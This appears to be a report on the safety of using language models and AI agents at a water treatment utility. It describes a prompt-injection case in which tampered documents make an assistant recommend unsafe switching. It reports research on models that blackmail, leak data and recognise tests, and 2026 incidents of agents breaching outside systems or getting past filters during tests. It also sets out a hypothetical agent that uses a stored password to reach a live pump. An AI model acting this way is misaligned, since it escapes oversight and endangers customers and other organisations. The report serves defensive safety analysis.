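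In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical case in which a grid operator uses an assistant that reads manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. The operator is tired and accepts it because it looks like normal procedure.

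Language models usually have some randomness built in, so the same question can get different answers. If the assistant gets a question wrong one time in 20, a tester who asks it once has a 95 per cent chance of missing the error. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, the tester would have to ask 59 times. Engineers can turn the randomness down, but operators will still word the question in different ways, which can also change the answer.

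Updates are another problem, because the supplier may run the model on its own computers and replace it at any time. If it does so every month and the utility needs three weeks to repeat its tests, the plant runs a tested version less than a third of the time. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest asking whether a product can run on site or without a constant connection to the vendor, which would make it easier to stay on a tested version. A shared model can also fail at many utilities on the same day. Thapa and colleagues take this danger seriously but found little research on it. Of their 226 sources, only 23 dealt with failures that spread between systems, while 157 dealt with what AI enables attackers and defenders to do.

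An agent's errors also add up over a long task. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes a 50-step task without a mistake only 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To complete the task without a mistake 99 per cent of the time, it could make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps. Both figures assume that mistakes are independent and that the agent doesn't correct them. Steps that are harmless individually can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent might silence an alarm for planned maintenance, take the second chlorine sensor out of service for cleaning, and then lower the dose.

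### Why the cyber agencies advise against language models

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", mainly because the agencies doubt that AI is dependable enough to make critical decisions by itself. Language models can hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false answers, and an operator who acts on one could damage equipment or create unsafe conditions.

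The agencies also note that these models are opaque, so staff may struggle to work out why an answer was wrong. Researchers are developing tools to explain AI decisions, but the agencies say it is unclear whether these tools are good enough for industrial plants. They also warn that when AI links actions more tightly, one failure is more likely to set off others.

This is expert judgement, and the guidance gives no error rates. But whoever wants to use the model has to show that it is safe enough, which would be very hard for a device like the chlorine limiter. Showing that the conventional limiter is reliable enough takes about 600 varied tests. If a language model did the limiter's job by reading messages and logs, nobody could say which 600 sets of messages represent real use, and the supplier's next update would make the results out of date.

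### Is it enough to keep them out of safety functions?

The utility can easily exclude language models from the guard and the limiter, because conventional devices already do those jobs. It is harder to keep a model's advice from influencing safety decisions. If an operator silences a low-chlorine alarm on the assistant's advice that the sensor is faulty, customers may get water with too little chlorine, even though the model had no formal role in safety decisions.

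A complete ban might lead staff to use other tools. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for AI that staff use without their organisation's approval, for example to troubleshoot a fault. An operator who consults a chatbot on a phone leaves no record for the utility to examine. An approved assistant that logs every answer and shows the relevant page of the manual could be safer than a ban that staff ignore, but the utility would need to check how often operators open the page.

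Excluding language models from safety functions is therefore sound, but the utility still needs rules for everything else they do.

### Narrow permissions and independent checks

Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which limits what an AI system may do, what it can connect to and how much damage a mistake can cause. The system reaches other software only through an intermediary, people approve important actions, and staff can undo changes. The table applies this to the invented assistant.

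| Task | Permission | Who or what checks it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a manual | Allowed | The operator, using the page it cites | The operator doesn't open the page |
| Draft a maintenance order | Draft only | A supervisor | A reasonable-looking order removes a sensor just before a storm |
| Propose a dose | A number with its unit | The guard described earlier | The dose is within the limits but higher than necessary |
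| Change alarms, sensor calibration or the guard's settings | None | The network gives it no route to them | Someone adds a connection later |

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a similar separation. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back into the plant. They also suggest that the plant handle the AI's recommendations through its existing procedure for approving changes.

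The guard applies the same arithmetic to a proposed dose whether it comes from a small neural network or a language-model assistant. The safety case for the residual therefore stays the same, as long as the assistant can't influence the pump, the sensors or the guard in any other way. A simpler model suits dosing better, and the assistant is more useful for reading manuals and planning repairs, where no simple range separates good output from bad. A person usually checks this work, and that person may be tired or in a hurry.

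Permissions also matter because people take time to stop an unsafe agent. Thapa and colleagues argue that infrastructure operators should measure the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until someone contains it, not just the speed or accuracy of the detector. Suppose a monitor at the utility detects a problem after one minute, the operator sees the alert five minutes later and takes 15 minutes to understand it, and getting approval and switching the agent off takes another 11. In those 32 minutes, an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 192 actions, while an agent permitted only one change an hour would probably make one at most.

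The survey collects proposals from other research and doesn't test bounded deployment. The research agenda from Zheng and colleagues also contains proposals rather than results. They would use large models as assistants that never control the plant directly, inside a simplex arrangement with a verified fallback, and they outline stages of research towards systems that regulators could certify. Their plan includes a written contract for each connection between a model and ordinary software, stating the conditions the model needs and what its output means, including units, time and uncertainty. For example, an assistant that estimates the river's cloudiness from a photograph must be able to report "unknown" when the picture is too dark, so that the next program doesn't treat a guess as a measurement.

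### What GURU's results show

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report measurements from a similarly designed system built by their employer, MSBAI, so the figures are the developer's own. In the GURU system, a language model turns a person's request into a structured record with quantities, units and limits. Specialised learned models propose actions, a rules engine blocks any that break a limit, and conventional physics software determines whether the result is valid.

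The main results come from simulations of air flowing around aircraft. The system ran 100 cases on unfamiliar shapes, and 74 converged, meaning the calculation settled on an answer. Under 1 per cent converged with the company's earlier workflow. Most of this gain came from changes other than the independent checks. The company had also replaced the program that divides the space around the aircraft into small cells, which raised the rate to 39 per cent even with randomly chosen settings. Learned models that chose better settings accounted for the rest.

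In an older experiment on 312 aircraft surfaces, the share of the surface with sufficiently fine cells fell from 98 to 85 per cent without the rules. The rules therefore improved the quality of the work, but this result doesn't show how often they would stop a dangerous action.

In the experiment closest to the utility's assistant, a language model operated ParaView, a program for displaying simulation results, and attempted 50 tasks three times each. With full information about the program, it succeeded in 82 of the 150 attempts. After further training, and with a database of instructions taken from manuals and tutorials, it succeeded in 112, or 75 per cent. A failed attempt to draw a chart wastes some time, but an agent that failed to carry out a quarter of its instructions in a treatment plant would be of little use, even if a guard stopped every dangerous mistake.

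In another experiment, learned controllers steered teams of simulated aircraft towards a target. The software weighed collisions against other goals instead of enforcing a minimum distance between aircraft. A later version of the controllers raised the share of successful missions from 56.1 to 69.5 per cent, but the share of simulations with a collision rose from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent. Grosvenor and colleagues say the distance between aircraft should become a hard limit with an independent check. The utility would make the same mistake if it trained an agent to avoid low chlorine without installing a guard.

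A guard can't catch every misunderstanding, though. Suppose that on a normal day, when the guard accepts doses from 2.4 to 2.8, an operator types "keep the dose below 2.8" and the language model records "set the dose to 2.8". The instruction passes, and customers get more chlorine by-products than necessary. The operator could prevent this by checking the record before the system acts on it.

GURU's results provide the least evidence about the application most like critical infrastructure. Grosvenor and colleagues describe a small nuclear reactor in which validated physics software would reject unsafe commands, but this check is still a design and they have not measured how well it works. They also believe that language models should not automate consequential safety decisions at all. For safety functions, then, giving a language model narrow permissions leads to much the same design as excluding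 it.

### Can tests show that a model has no hidden objectives?

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that regulators need evidence from inside the model. Laws and guidelines increasingly call for proof that a model has no hidden objectives or will not escape human control. Testers can't provide this proof by observing the model's behaviour, because a model that conceals an objective during tests produces the same results as one without that objective.

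Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as how robust a model is to specified changes in its input. Tests can also show that a model has a particular ability, since testers only need to see it succeed. They object to using tests to support claims that something is absent.

The objection is strongest if models can tell a test from real use. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which models from several developers blackmailed people or leaked data when researchers created a conflict of goals. The models could also distinguish test settings from real ones. In related research, controls on how models escalate a problem greatly reduced the blackmail, though Seth and Sankarapu argue that the underlying tendency remained.

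If an AI system recognises even some of its tests, its results before release can look much too good. Suppose the invented assistant breaks a rule in 1 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and always obeys the rule in those. In 3,000 tests, the testers should expect about 3 violations instead of 30.

Recognition also weakens the evidence from a clean run. An earlier section gave 3/n as the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests. If the model recognises a share r of the tests and behaves perfectly in them, only the others provide evidence, and the bound becomes:

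3 ÷ [n(1 − r)]

| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| All | No useful bound |

A model may recognise a test without saying so, so testers can't rely on counting the cases in which it mentions one. They can make tests harder to recognise by using the plant's own logs and the operators' usual wording. Shadow operation on live data is better still, but it is difficult with an agent because the test software has to reply convincingly to the agent's commands. If the agent orders a valve to close and the software reports that it has closed, but the live flow reading doesn't change, the agent has a clue that the reply was simulated.

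### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu want developers to let evaluators examine the values a model computes internally as well as its answers. One tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads these values while the model runs. In a study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. In another, a probe showed that a model's internal signs of intending to refuse a request dropped sharply before it wrote its answer, a change that wasn't visible in the answer itself.

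They also propose comparing a model before and after training, and using activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another to find which ones cause a behaviour.

These methods are promising but not ready to support a safety case by themselves. To measure a probe's accuracy, researchers need examples known to be deceptive, and a real hidden objective might look different inside the model. If the utility's assistant gave 300 answers a day, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about three false alarms. In a contest that Seth and Sankarapu also cite, teams with tools for examining a model's internals did better at finding a hidden objective than a team without access to the data, though the data could explain some of that advantage.

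Seth and Sankarapu say that research on models' internal workings is not mature enough to fill the gap. Outside evaluators also lack routine access to models' internal values, and a water utility is even less likely to get it, so the developer or a national testing body would have to do this work for all operators. Under the proposal, developers would grant access voluntarily, so a utility couldn't count on it.

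The utility may not need this evidence if it keeps the assistant's permissions narrow. The safety case for the residual relies on the guard, whatever the model's objectives are. If the assistant could send any command over the plant's network, the utility would have to show that the assistant would never choose a harmful one. Tests can't show this, and methods for looking inside the model can't yet. Seth and Sankarapu's argument is therefore a good reason to refuse such an agent broad access.

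### The test environment needs its own hazard analysis

Engineers normally test a system away from the live plant so that its mistakes do no harm, but incidents in 2026 showed that AI agents can reach outside systems during testing or training. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent had got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

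In a hazard analysis of the utility's test environment, the losses would include harm to customers and damage to other organisations. The main hazard would be a working route from the test environment to a real system. For example, engineers might copy the plant's software onto a test computer and forget to remove a stored password for remote maintenance. When they ask the agent to restore the chlorine flow in a simulated fault, it could find the password, connect to the real pump and raise the dose there. The test might look successful in the agent's records.

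The analysis would lead to requirements that engineers can check before they start the agent:

- The test network has no physical or wireless connection to the plant or the internet.
- All passwords in the test environment are dummies that work nowhere else.
- The scoring software runs on a computer that the agent can't reach.
- A person who is watching the test can cut the power without using the software under test.

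Before the test, an engineer should try to reach the live pump from the test computer. The utility should repeat this check whenever anyone changes the set-up, because a single new cable could connect the two. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the utility can't fully disconnect the test from the internet. It would have to allow a connection only to the supplier's service and ask the supplier what that service can reach.

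These incidents don't show how often an agent would behave this way at a waterworks. The break-in at Hugging Face and the breaches that Anthropic disclosed came from cybersecurity tests, in which the agents' task involved hacking. An assistant that summarises manuals has a different task and may have no tools for reaching other computers. Estimating a rate would also require knowing how many comparable tests passed without incident.

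They are even weaker evidence about narrow industrial models. The chlorine controller can only return a dose, so it can't search for passwords or contact another computer. Its tests can still cause harm, for instance if a technician mistakenly connects the test rig to the real pump, but the utility can prevent this with ordinary electrical isolation.
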